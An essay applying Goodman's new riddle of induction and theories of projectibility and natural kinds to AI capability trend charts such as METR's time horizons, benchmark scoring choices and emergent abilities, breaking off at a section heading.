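# Which AI capability and safety trends are projectible and which are gerrymandered

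## Goodman's riddle applied to a trend line

A trend in artificial intelligence usually reaches the public as a line on a chart that plots test scores, task lengths or error rates against time or computing power. People extend such lines to forecast what AI systems will be able to do and how safe they will be. Philosophers of science call a description *projectible* when the cases in which it has held so far are good evidence about cases not yet observed. In the 1940s and 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that many descriptions fit the past perfectly but are not projectible, and that logic alone cannot separate them from the ones that are. A trend line can likewise fit past data without being good evidence about future results.

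The best-known chart in the field comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models software tasks, estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and computes a *time horizon* for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A statistical reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fits several curves to METR's results up to the model GPT-5.2. On one curve, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months and reaches a month of human work in September 2028, with a 95% interval that starts in March of that year. On another, the doublings speed up, and the central estimate for the same milestone is November 2027, before the first curve's interval begins. A third curve levels off and almost never reaches a month. All three do about equally well on a standard measure of how closely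 a fitted curve predicts results left out of the fit, so the past results are not enough to choose between them.

### Green, grue and bleen

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that people cannot use logic alone to get from what they have observed to what they have not. Bread has nourished them so far, but it does not follow that it will tomorrow. He attributed their confidence that it will to habit, the tendency to expect what they have regularly experienced.

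Goodman took Hume's answer seriously but found a gap in it. People form habits from only some of the regularities they meet, and Hume had not explained which. Goodman's example, best known from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is an invented colour word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a fixed date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. An object does not have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald in a museum today will still be both green and grue in 2031.

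Every emerald that people have seen so far was green. Each was also grue, since someone saw it before 2030 and it was green. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, then these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses conflict over the first emerald dug up in 2030, which is green on one and blue on the other. The lecture notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* describe how this refutes a seemingly safe first step in the logic of induction, the claim that instances confirm a generalisation. If that claim were true, the same emeralds would support almost any prediction, given a suitably odd word in place of "grue".

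Goodman argued that mentioning a date doesn't disqualify grue, though this is most people's first objection to it. He added a partner word, *bleen*. An object is bleen if someone observes it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would need a date to define "green". For that speaker, a thing is green if someone observes it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. A ban on dates would also rule out good hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, a description that cosmologists use in their hypotheses even though it is tied to a particular time.

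Slate Star Codex's *The Guardian vs. Induction*, a blog post about a forecasting chart, argues that green is simply what the eye registers, so the green hypothesis is simpler and Occam's razor favours it. That may well be right, but the argument depends on which words should count as basic, and observing emeralds can't settle that because the observations fit both hypotheses. Goodman's own solution also relied on something beyond the emeralds. He appealed to *entrenchment*, the record of a word's use in past predictions, while others have appealed to *natural kinds*, groupings whose members share properties for a common reason.

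Goodman called a generalisation *lawlike* if its instances confirm it. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is some evidence that the next piece will. But if the first ten men in a room are all third sons, that is no reason to expect the eleventh to be one, and if he is, the generalisation about the room is true only by accident. Generalisations about AI can be of either kind. The claim that models trained on more text get better at predicting text is at least a candidate for a law. It could be just as true that every past record on some test was set on an odd-numbered day of the month, but that would be no reason to expect the same of the next record.

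### Many curves, and more than one straight line

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also says that grue is an instance of a very common predicament, since many different curves pass through any finite set of points. Suppose a quantity is 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. If it is doubling, next year's value is 8. But the three values also lie exactly on the curve (x² − x + 2)/2, where x is the number of the year, and that curve's next value is 7. Now add c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), where c is any number. This term is zero in each of the first three years, so the curve still fits them exactly, but the fourth value becomes 7 + 6c. With c = −1, the quantity falls back to 1. Choosing c appropriately gives any fourth value at all.

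Insisting that a trend continue in a straight line gives a definite forecast only once the axis is fixed, because a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. Suppose a model's time horizon was two hours last year and is four hours now. Extending a straight line on a chart marked in hours gives six hours for next year. On a logarithmic chart, where equal heights stand for equal multiples, it gives eight. If h is the time horizon and t is time, the straight line log h = a + bt on the logarithmic chart is the exponential curve h = e^(a + bt) on the chart marked in hours.

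Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares METR's chart, which curves upward, with an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests, which rises at a modest, steady slope. Lewis argues that the two are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. Choosing between them would require a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of extra ability, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra warmth, and nobody has such a scale. Hours are not such a scale either. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If ability were proportional to hours, that single step would exceed all earlier progress combined.

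The logarithmic scale also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and span the same height on METR's chart.

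The axis even affects what counts as a close fit. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the leading models in METR's data. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the newest models, whose horizons are much longer, dominate the total error. They concede that the comparison is not fair. METR explains on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it avoids S-curves because their left side looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the predicted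 ceiling.

Results from new models soon ruled out this S-curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should have been under five hours. Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling in the same month the paper appeared. Cotra gives a wide 95% interval for its horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower bound is above five hours.

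Ge and colleagues' second, more interesting curve treats ability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. It matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Correctly continuing a trend is no evidence for a later break in it, so the match before July doesn't support the levelling off. The blog post on The Guardian's chart illustrates this. The newspaper had reported that forty years of data had followed the curves in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book forecasting the collapse of civilisation, and concluded that the book was right. The post replied with a joke chart of the number of bears in Britain, which is accurate up to the present day and then shows a sudden, enormous increase.

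A predicted break in a trend needs a reason, and Ge and colleagues gave one. They argued that progress in reasoning would run out, as progress in the underlying models had, unless there was another breakthrough. Their curve is therefore much better justified than the bears, but it has predicted poorly so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR post from November 2026, presents new measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises press accounts of the post, reports that the best models now complete tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

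This doesn't rule out either forecast for 2027, because the horizon rises fast on both. Between the two estimates, METR added much longer tasks to its suite. The test had therefore changed along with the models, so the fall in doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 isn't clear evidence for the accelerating curve.

### The parts of a trend claim

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. *Post-training* is further training that makes the model follow instructions, use tools or reason at length before it answers. The *frontier* at a given date is the best score any model has achieved by then, so it can stay flat but never fall. The *fitted slope* is the steepness of the line that comes closest to the points. On a logarithmic chart, a slope of b per year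 (in natural logarithms) means a doubling time of 0.69/b years.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A test can run out of hard items before anyone scores 100%. The Decoder reported that when METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, only five of METR's 228 tasks were rated at 16 hours or more, and METR declined to give precise figures above that length.

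A *trend claim* is a claim that a certain metric, for a certain population of models, changes at a certain rate along a certain axis over a certain range. The metric itself depends on two further choices, the test items and the *scoring rule* that turns answers into a number. Changing any of these can create or remove a pattern.

Whether AI progress has sped up can depend on the metric. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics but not on a fourth, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. The first three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where developers have focused much of their training. The WeirdML V2 series is also short, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration in it. The scoring method also matters, as METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when its researchers judge the work as a whole instead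 of relying on automatic checks.

The choice of test items can matter more than anything else. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a screen, at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google had reported for real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer.

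The population is easy to overlook because a chart does not show the models that are missing from it. Ge and colleagues used 15 of the 28 models in METR's data, those METR had labelled state of the art. That choice is sensible for a question about the frontier but useless for one about the typical product. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models; at one point, GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. The choice of horizontal axis also affects the trend. If a company splits each upgrade into two half-sized releases and releases twice as often, progress per release halves while progress per year stays the same.

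The slope also depends on the range of dates used to fit the line. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer history. A doubling every 210 days multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and a doubling every 135 days by 6.5. Cotra had to choose between such slopes in January 2026 when she forecast the horizon for the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours, but she allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The best models had reached about 40 hours, a working week, by November.

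### A metric with a date in it

A grue-like metric is easy to build. In an invented example, tests A and B measure the same skill, but B is much harder. Metric M is the best score on A through the end of 2026 and the best score on B from 2027 on.

| Year | Best score on A | Best score on B | Metric M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| 2024 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| 2025 | 78 | 11 | 78 |
| 2026 | 90 | 22 | 90 |
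| 2027 | 95 | 38 | 38 |

M and the score on A are identical until the end of 2026, so four years of rising numbers fit "scores on A are rising" and "M is rising" equally well. M then falls by 52 points in a year when the best scores on both tests rose. Let N be the score on B until the end of 2026 and the score on A afterwards. The score on A is then "M until the end of 2026, N from 2027", so an analyst could object that the score on A is the measure with a date in its definition.

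An analyst who noticed the drop would probably try to join the two series at 2026, when both tests have a score. Adding B's later gain of 16 points to A's 90 gives 106 for 2027. Multiplying B's scores so that its 22 in 2026 matches A's 90 gives 155. The actual 2027 score on test A is 95. Progress in 2027 is therefore 5, 16 or 65 points, depending on which method the analyst uses. The switch from A to B may still have been reasonable, since A was close to saturation and test-makers often replace saturated tests.

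Nobody in this example has cheated, but a trend can be *gerrymandered* without cheating. In politics, the word describes electoral districts whose boundaries somebody drew to fix the result. Applied to AI trends, it describes a metric or a set of cases whose boundaries produce the reported pattern, whether on purpose or, as often happens, by accident. Lewis observes that people design benchmarks to tell current and near-future models apart, which a test that every model passes or every model fails can't do. The difficulty of the tests therefore follows the models' abilities, and part of any long trend may reflect how the designers spaced that difficulty, even if no company ever trained for a test.

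An error in the analysis can also distort a trend line. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistaken term in its fitting procedure (METR, 2026). This lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so the published trend had been somewhat too steep.

Because the definition leaves motives out, one can test for gerrymandering by redrawing the boundary in some other reasonable place and seeing whether the pattern is still there. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, did this with the human completion times behind METR's chart, which are often rough estimates. A systematic error in them as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not check from the public data whether METR's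 harder tasks had gone to stronger people, which could change the doubling time too.

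## Accounts of why some predicates project, and the tests they suggest

ErnestScribbler's check gave no reason to expect the slope of METR's chart to continue. Philosophers responding to Goodman have tried to say what would count as such a reason, and psychologists who design tests have worked on a closely related problem. Their answers are easiest to compare when applied to a metric with no history.

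Suppose a laboratory collects 200 faults from software projects and records the share that each AI model repairs without breaking anything else. Call this share the *fix rate*. Across twelve models, it climbs from 20% for the oldest to 60% for the newest. Define the *flix rate* as the fix rate for models released by the end of 2026, and as 100% minus the fix rate for models released later. All twelve models came out before 2027, so the flix rate has also climbed from 20% to 60%. If a forecaster extends both trends to 80% in 2027, the fix rate forecast implies that the newest model that year will repair 80% of the faults, while the flix rate forecast implies that it will repair 20%.

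An account of projectibility is much more useful if it helps with disagreements over sensible metrics as well as ruling out the flix rate, which nobody would seriously extrapolate. For example, analysts disagree over whether a model that repairs a fault but breaks one minor feature should get partial credit.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution, in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, relies on the history of prediction. To *project* a hypothesis, in his sense, is to adopt it when it has some confirming cases, no known counterexamples and some cases still undecided. A predicate becomes entrenched as people project hypotheses that contain it. If two hypotheses conflict and one has much better entrenched predicates, Goodman rejects the other. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so he rejects "all emeralds are grue" in favor of "all emeralds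 are green".

In 1970 Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler refined the rule so that if two hypotheses conflict and no better entrenched hypothesis eliminates either, neither is projectible for now. That is sensible for the three curves that fit METR's data about equally well. Scientists have long used steady exponentials, accelerating growth and levelling off, so we can't use entrenchment to choose between them.

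Critics usually object that this rule would shut out every new predicate, including the fix rate, which is as new as the flix rate. Goodman replied that entrenchment belongs to the class a predicate picks out, so a new word for an old class takes over the old word's record. The rule also doesn't exclude a new predicate that has no better entrenched rival. Most importantly, he argued that a predicate can inherit entrenchment from a *parent*, a predicate that applies to whole classes, including the one the new predicate picks out. Nobody has made predictions about the marbles in a bag filled this morning, but people have made many about bagfuls of marbles, so "marble in this bag" inherits entrenchment from "bagful of marbles".

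The fix rate likewise belongs to the family of pass rates on a fixed set of tasks, which teachers and engineers have long used in predictions. The flix rate counts successes until the end of 2026 and failures afterwards, so it does not belong to that family, and inherited entrenchment correctly rules it out.

But a fix rate with partial credit is also a pass rate on a fixed set of tasks, and inherits just as much entrenchment from that, so entrenchment doesn't help here. Entrenchment also depends on how often people have used a predicate to make predictions, not on how often those predictions were right. METR's time horizon becomes more entrenched whenever someone extrapolates the trend, even if the forecast fails.

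Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, raises a deeper difficulty. Goodman relied on facts about language instead of facts about which classes matter in nature, but Dorst argues that the linguistic facts are no more accessible. Everything people have correctly called green so far was also grue, so the record of their words does not settle, on its own, which of the two classes they were making predictions about.

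### Similarity and naturalness

Other philosophers explain projectibility by features of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if its boundaries follow the structure of nature rather than what people want or do. W. V. Quine argued in a 1969 essay that projectible predicates pick out similar things. Any two green emeralds are alike in colour, but two grue emeralds may not be, because one may be green and the other blue.

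People still need a reason to trust their sense of what is similar. Quine found one in natural selection, according to Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Recognising green things helped people's ancestors survive, and recognising grue things would not have. But Quine did not think this sense was good enough for science. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) quotes him describing similarity as an animal endowment that changes as a person matures and eventually gives way to standards based on scientific theory. Dolphins look like fish, but zoologists class them with mammals, which gives better predictions about how they breathe and feed their young.

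Natural selection has not prepared people to judge which software faults are alike for a language model. An engineer may see the laboratory's 200 faults as one sort of job when they are several sorts for a model. Conversely, Fithian's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks look different to people but are almost equally hard for AI. Image-recognition networks can differ from people even more. Buckner describes a picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers altered it too slightly for a person to notice. So on Quine's account, a forecaster can project the fix rate to other faults if they resemble the 200 in the ways that matter for models, and the only way to find out whether they do is to test models on other faults.

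The philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis who wrote *General capability*) held in a 1983 paper that naturalness comes in degrees. A few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. Others are more natural the simpler their definitions in terms of those few. This breaks the symmetry between green and grue, because on Lewis's view, which words are basic doesn't depend on which ones a speaker grew up with.

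Nobody could write out a definition of the fix rate in terms of mass and charge. Still, the simplest definition of the flix rate presumably uses the fix rate and adds a date and a subtraction, so the flix rate is less natural. No such comparison is possible between the fix rate and its partial-credit version. Lewis's account explains what would make an answer good, but an analyst can't use it to find one.

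### Causes, and classifications that change their objects

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, finds the argument for causes in John Locke's seventeenth-century work. Suppose every observed sample of a substance has dissolved in acid because of its inner structure. These observations give us reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think its structure is similar. We would have no reason to think so if people had drawn the boundaries of the substance arbitrarily.

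On Boyd's account, the members of a kind tend to share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. No member needs all of them. Tigers, for example, resemble one another because they share ancestors and interbreed, and a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Boyd holds that people have to discover the definition of such a kind, since it depends on the world's causal structure, not on convention.

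This account explains better than the others when a forecaster should stop extrapolating a trend. Suppose the fix rate has risen because developers keep training models on large collections of faults whose fixes a computer can check. Past scores then support a prediction as long as this training continues and keeps working. If developers run out of useful faults, the twelve old scores no longer support the prediction, even though they are still accurate.

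Deciding whether a mechanism is still operating takes judgement, though. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that which mechanisms define kinds, and when two mechanisms are of the same type, unavoidably dep
ends partly on convention. If developers replace one training method with another, a forecaster can say that the old cause has ended or that the same cause, "better training", is still operating. A forecaster who chooses between these descriptions after seeing the new scores can defend almost any trend.

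The philosopher Ian Hacking described kinds that change because people use them. In Boyd's summary of the argument, classifying people changes how they see themselves and behave, which changes what there is to classify. Hacking concluded that such kinds depend partly on the classifiers and that philosophers should not treat them as natural.

With AI metrics, the loop runs through the developers. If they start training towards the fix rate, a high score may come from practice on similar faults rather than from whatever produced the earlier scores. The metric's name and formula stay the same, but how it relates to performance on other work changes. Boyd replies to Hacking that social kinds can still support induction if causal structure fixes their membership. The loop is itself a cause, so someone who understood it might predict that scores on published tests will rise faster than scores on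 secret ones. That prediction would be sound, but it wouldn't show how well models repair software in general.

Hacking later became more sceptical. In *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* (2007), he grants that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that there is any useful class of natural kinds. Like Goodman, he accepts only *relevant* kinds. On this view, a metric could be a good choice for one purpose and a bad one for another, which is also the conclusion of the literature on measurement.

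### Whether "natural" only renames "projectible"

All these appeals to nature face the same objection. If the only evidence that green is natural is that predictions about green things succeed, then calling it natural adds nothing to calling it projectible. Buckner argues similarly that Goodman's own word only names the solution unless there is an independent account of what it means. Leaving the question to science doesn't obviously help, because science is itself inductive and so seems to need projectible predicates from the start. *Projectibility and Science* (2024) defends that approach but acknowledges this difficulty.

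One reply is that people can learn from experience which sorts of predicate have worked before. Boyd calls this induction about induction and attributes it to Quine. It brings in evidence from outside the case at hand, though it doesn't justify induction to someone who doubts all of it. For example, an analyst who wonders whether the fix rate will keep rising can look up what happened to earlier pass rates after they reached 60%. Boyd's appeal to mechanisms also has independent content, because one can investigate a training method without extrapolating a trend.

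Buckner also gives a reason to think that "projectible" and "natural" mean different things. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on images altered to fool image classifiers, and the networks could still classify ordinary photographs. The networks had evidently learned patterns that are useful for prediction but that people can't see. Such patterns may be projectible without being natural in Quine's sense. Buckner warns that some may be artefacts, like lens flare, which can be useful for prediction without being a feature of the thing photographed.

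Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, used simulations to test whether a property has to be natural for people to project it reliably. They picked an arbitrary set from 10,000 simulated objects and used random samples of 100 to estimate what share of the objects belonged to it. In the worst case, the average error was about four percentage points. The members had nothing in common except that the computer had picked them, so reliable projection does not require a natural property.

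Thorn and Schurz then built worlds of a million objects that clustered around eight prototypes, and compared two ways of sorting the objects into eight categories. The more natural way grouped similar objects together, and the other divided one of the objects' four measured qualities into eight equal slices. For each of six sample sizes, they generated 100,000 worlds and measured how much each category's share of objects differed between the sample and the whole world. The natural categories gave smaller errors when the sample was small, but this advantage faded as the sample grew. Thorn and Schurz call the difference small but not inconsequential.

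AI trends rest on small samples, such as Ge and colleagues' 15 models. This is some reason to group models and tasks by real similarities, such as how developers trained the models. But the simulations assume random sampling, and a forecaster in 2026 cannot sample a model from 2028. They also assume that an object's properties do not depend on whether it is in the sample. That second assumption fails if models solve certain faults because the laboratory published them. A forecaster therefore can't use the result to decide how far to extend a trend line.

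### From a score to a claim about ability

Psychologists faced a version of Goodman's problem when they began to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such a thing a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores measure the construct. "Reasoning" and "coding ability" are constructs too. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a review by Bean and colleagues that documents weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks.

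Researchers can give a construct a definite meaning by stating what it should be related to. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a set of predictions a *nomological network*. Freiesleben, whose work Reynolds discusses, argues that researchers should embed AI capability benchmarks in these networks. If the fix rate measures debugging ability, then models with high rates should also do well on faults in less common programming languages and save engineers time. If these predictions fail, the fix rate measures something narrower than its users suppose. A partial-credit version may predict these results better or worse, so the network can help researchers choose between sensible metrics that entrenchment could not separate.

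Another tradition, associated with the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, holds that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of test scores, not to the test itself. Reynolds applies this to projectibility. A model's success on a set of legal questions might be an instance of general legal reasoning, of answering questions about texts that come with the question, or of recognising patterns from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the scored answers, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for research that requires finding current law. More questions of the same type would not distinguish them, just as more green emeralds observed before 2030 would not distinguish green from grue.

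Reynolds concludes that projectibility belongs to a particular inference, from observed results to specified unobserved cases under stated conditions, so it makes no sense to call a benchmark projectible without specifying the inference. Reynolds's *projectibility audit* examines an argument one inference at a time. For each empirical step, the analyst writes down the system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period for both the evidence and the target, then judges the inference supported, defeated or unresolved.

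Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm that wants AI-drafted memos on two kinds of question, with lawyers reviewing every draft. The firm will tolerate serious defects in at most 3% of final memos. It tests 200 requests of each kind. On termination clauses, one final memo is defective, and the upper 95% bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the evidence supports this use. When irrelevant cases appear high in the search results, two memos are defective and the upper bound is 3.11%, which leaves the question unresolved. On notice periods, 18 memos are defective, and even the lower bound is 5.90%, which defeats the proposed use.

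The verdict is also unresolved for next year's version of the software, because the firm has not tested it, and evidence about the current version doesn't carry over just because the product name is the same. Forecasts from AI trends always depend on this kind of inference from tested systems to untested ones, since they are about models that nobody has built. Forecasters can't avoid it the way the law firm can, by keeping its software fixed or testing again after an update.

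### Sound steps that do not make a chain

Arguments about AI often chain several inferences, for example from a benchmark score to how well a model drafts, and from drafting quality to the quality of the finished work. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step does not guarantee good evidence for the whole chain.

Sometimes studies of separate steps leave a gap between them. In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions about supplied texts correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for cases. Even if both figures are right, a fifth of the finished memos could be seriously defective because the application omits an important case and the lawyers do not check for omissions, which neither study measured. Reynolds also reports a real case in which companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations,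 saying that the tools searched trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues then tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for both.

A chain can also fail when its steps do meet. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether a defect remains after review. The probability that a defect remains, given the score, is

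P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum runs over the possible draft outcomes d. A study of reviewers usually estimates P(Z | D), without B. Using this instead is safe if the benchmark score gives no further information about review once one knows whether the draft is defective. Reynolds points out that it may well do so. High-scoring systems might make subtler mistakes.

To see how much this can matter, suppose two systems each write 100 drafts, and reviewers catch 54 of the 60 defects, or 90%.

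| System | Defects in drafts | Defects caught | Defects left | Defects left if reviewers caught 90% from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Low benchmark score | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which system writes better drafts, and the average catch rate is also correct, but combining them ranks the finished work incorrectly. An analyst who had kept each system's results separate would have noticed the error.

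### Equal averages

Averages can hide differences between test items in the same way. Suppose a model attempts the same N items under two conditions, and its score on item i changes by δᵢ. The net change is the mean of the δᵢ. The *item instability* is the mean of their absolute values, so gains and losses can't cancel.

Reynolds constructs three cases, each with 100 items and a net change of zero. In the first, no item changes. In the second, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20, so item instability is 0.20. In the third, no item changes, but ten items have a large expected loss under both conditions. Reporting only the net change makes these cases look identical. Also reporting item instability reveals the changes in the second case, but readers need the size of the losses to see the danger in the third.

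Something like the second case occurs in practice. Zhang and colleagues, whose data Reynolds reports, added irrelevant context to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks. The median absolute net change was .0068, and the median item instability was .0678, about ten times as large. Ordinary variation between runs also raises item instability, so the added context may not have caused all of it. The comparisons also share items and related models, and Reynolds does not treat them as 32 independent results. They still show that a stable average is poor evidence that individual items are stable.

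The same thing can happen along a trend. If the fix rate rises from 58% to 60%, the newer model repairs four more of the 200 faults. It may repair everything the older model did plus four more, or it may repair 50 faults the older model missed and miss 46 that the older model repaired. For a company whose software has faults like those 46, the newer model is worse.

### Five tests of a trend claim

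These accounts suggest five checks on a trend claim. Which of them matter depends on the forecast and on what people dispute about it.

*Rescoring* means recomputing the trend with other reasonable scoring rules and scales. The analyst might give the twelve models partial credit, or plot the odds of a repair instead of the percentage. If the pattern disappears, it depended on the scoring. Goodman's account helps decide which alternatives are reasonable. Without such a limit, every trend would fail this test, because the flix rate is also a way of scoring the answers. Freiesleben's networks can then narrow the choice to scores that relate to other things as the construct should. But all the rules use the same answers, so even a trend that holds under all of them may be specific to those 200 faults.

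To find that out, the analyst can repeat the calculation with other items and other models, which is called *resampling*. Quine's account supports this test, because people can't tell by looking which tasks are alike for a machine. So do Thorn and Schurz's simulations, which show how a sample can mislead even under ideal conditions. New items should come from different sources where possible. If the laboratory collects 200 more faults from the same projects in the same way, a matching result supports predictions about faults from those projects and little else. The analyst can also leave out each developer's models in turn, to see whether one company's models produced the trend. But resampling uses only existing models, and the next generation may differ from all of them.

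A test on *new cases* compares later results with predictions that the forecaster fixed in advance. It follows directly from Goodman's idea of projection, which concerns undecided cases, and from Reynolds's treatment of the period as part of every claim. The forecaster should name the metric, the date and the range of results that would count as a miss, and should choose a case on which the rival predicates disagree. A correct forecast of the fix rate for December 2026 supports the flix rate equally well, but a result from 2027 can distinguish them. Passing is the most direct evidence that a trend projects, but one success may be luck, and it supports the trend only as far ahead as the forecast reached.

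The *mechanism* test is whether anyone knows what caused the trend and whether that cause is still operating. Boyd's account is the main support for this test, and Hacking's adds that the metric itself may have become part of the cause. Because of Craver's point about convention, forecasters should say beforehand what they would count as a change of mechanism. The best evidence comes from something other than the trend, such as an experiment in which developers remove a training method and the gain disappears. But a known cause does not determine the rate of progress. Ge and colleagues gave a cause for the slowdown they predicted, but the new measurements contradicted their prediction.

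Finally, *agreement* asks whether independently built measures show the same pattern. Freiesleben's networks support this test, since a real ability should appear in more than one place. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses fever to show how measures can improve one another. People used feeling hot, thermometer readings, calibration standards and estimates of normal body temperature to correct each other, and all of them changed over time. Agreement between measures of AI counts for little unless the measures are independent, and three tests made from the same questions are not. Even real agreement may not show how models behave in practical use. Jung and colleagues, whose results Reynolds reports in the paper on benchmarks, gave language models questionnaires designed for people. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at .47, in line with the theory behind the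 questionnaires. This is evidence about what the questionnaires measure, but not about how the models behave when people use them.

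## Emergent abilities and the choice of scoring rule

The best-known rescoring of an AI trend concerned charts from 2022 in which language models seemed to acquire abilities suddenly. Researchers had plotted test scores against the computing power used to train each model. On many tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing through several tenfold increases in compute and then rose steeply.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists emergent abilities among the most interesting phenomena in scaling,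 and also mentions the objection that they are an artefact of scoring.

While scores stay flat as models grow, a forecaster faces the problem Goodman described. The hypotheses "models score at chance" and "models score at chance up to this size and well above chance beyond it" both fit every model tested so far. The dispute is over whether scoring the same answers differently would have distinguished between them.

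### The evidence for sudden jumps

Wei and colleagues' main chart covers eight tests and five families of models. Each model saw a few worked examples and then a new question, with no further training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google's LaMDA stayed near zero until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

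Flat scores across model sizes can badly mislead researchers about what larger models will do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much training compute, later beat chance without that change.

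Model size does not fully explain when abilities emerge, though. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or architecture may explain the difference, and they state that the same ability can appear at different model sizes.

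Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that requiring an exact match can hide steady improvement in long answers. On six BIG-bench tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the correct answer while their scores were still near chance. But the researchers thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks and because they could not use the steady improvement to predict where a jump would come.

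### From one token to a whole answer

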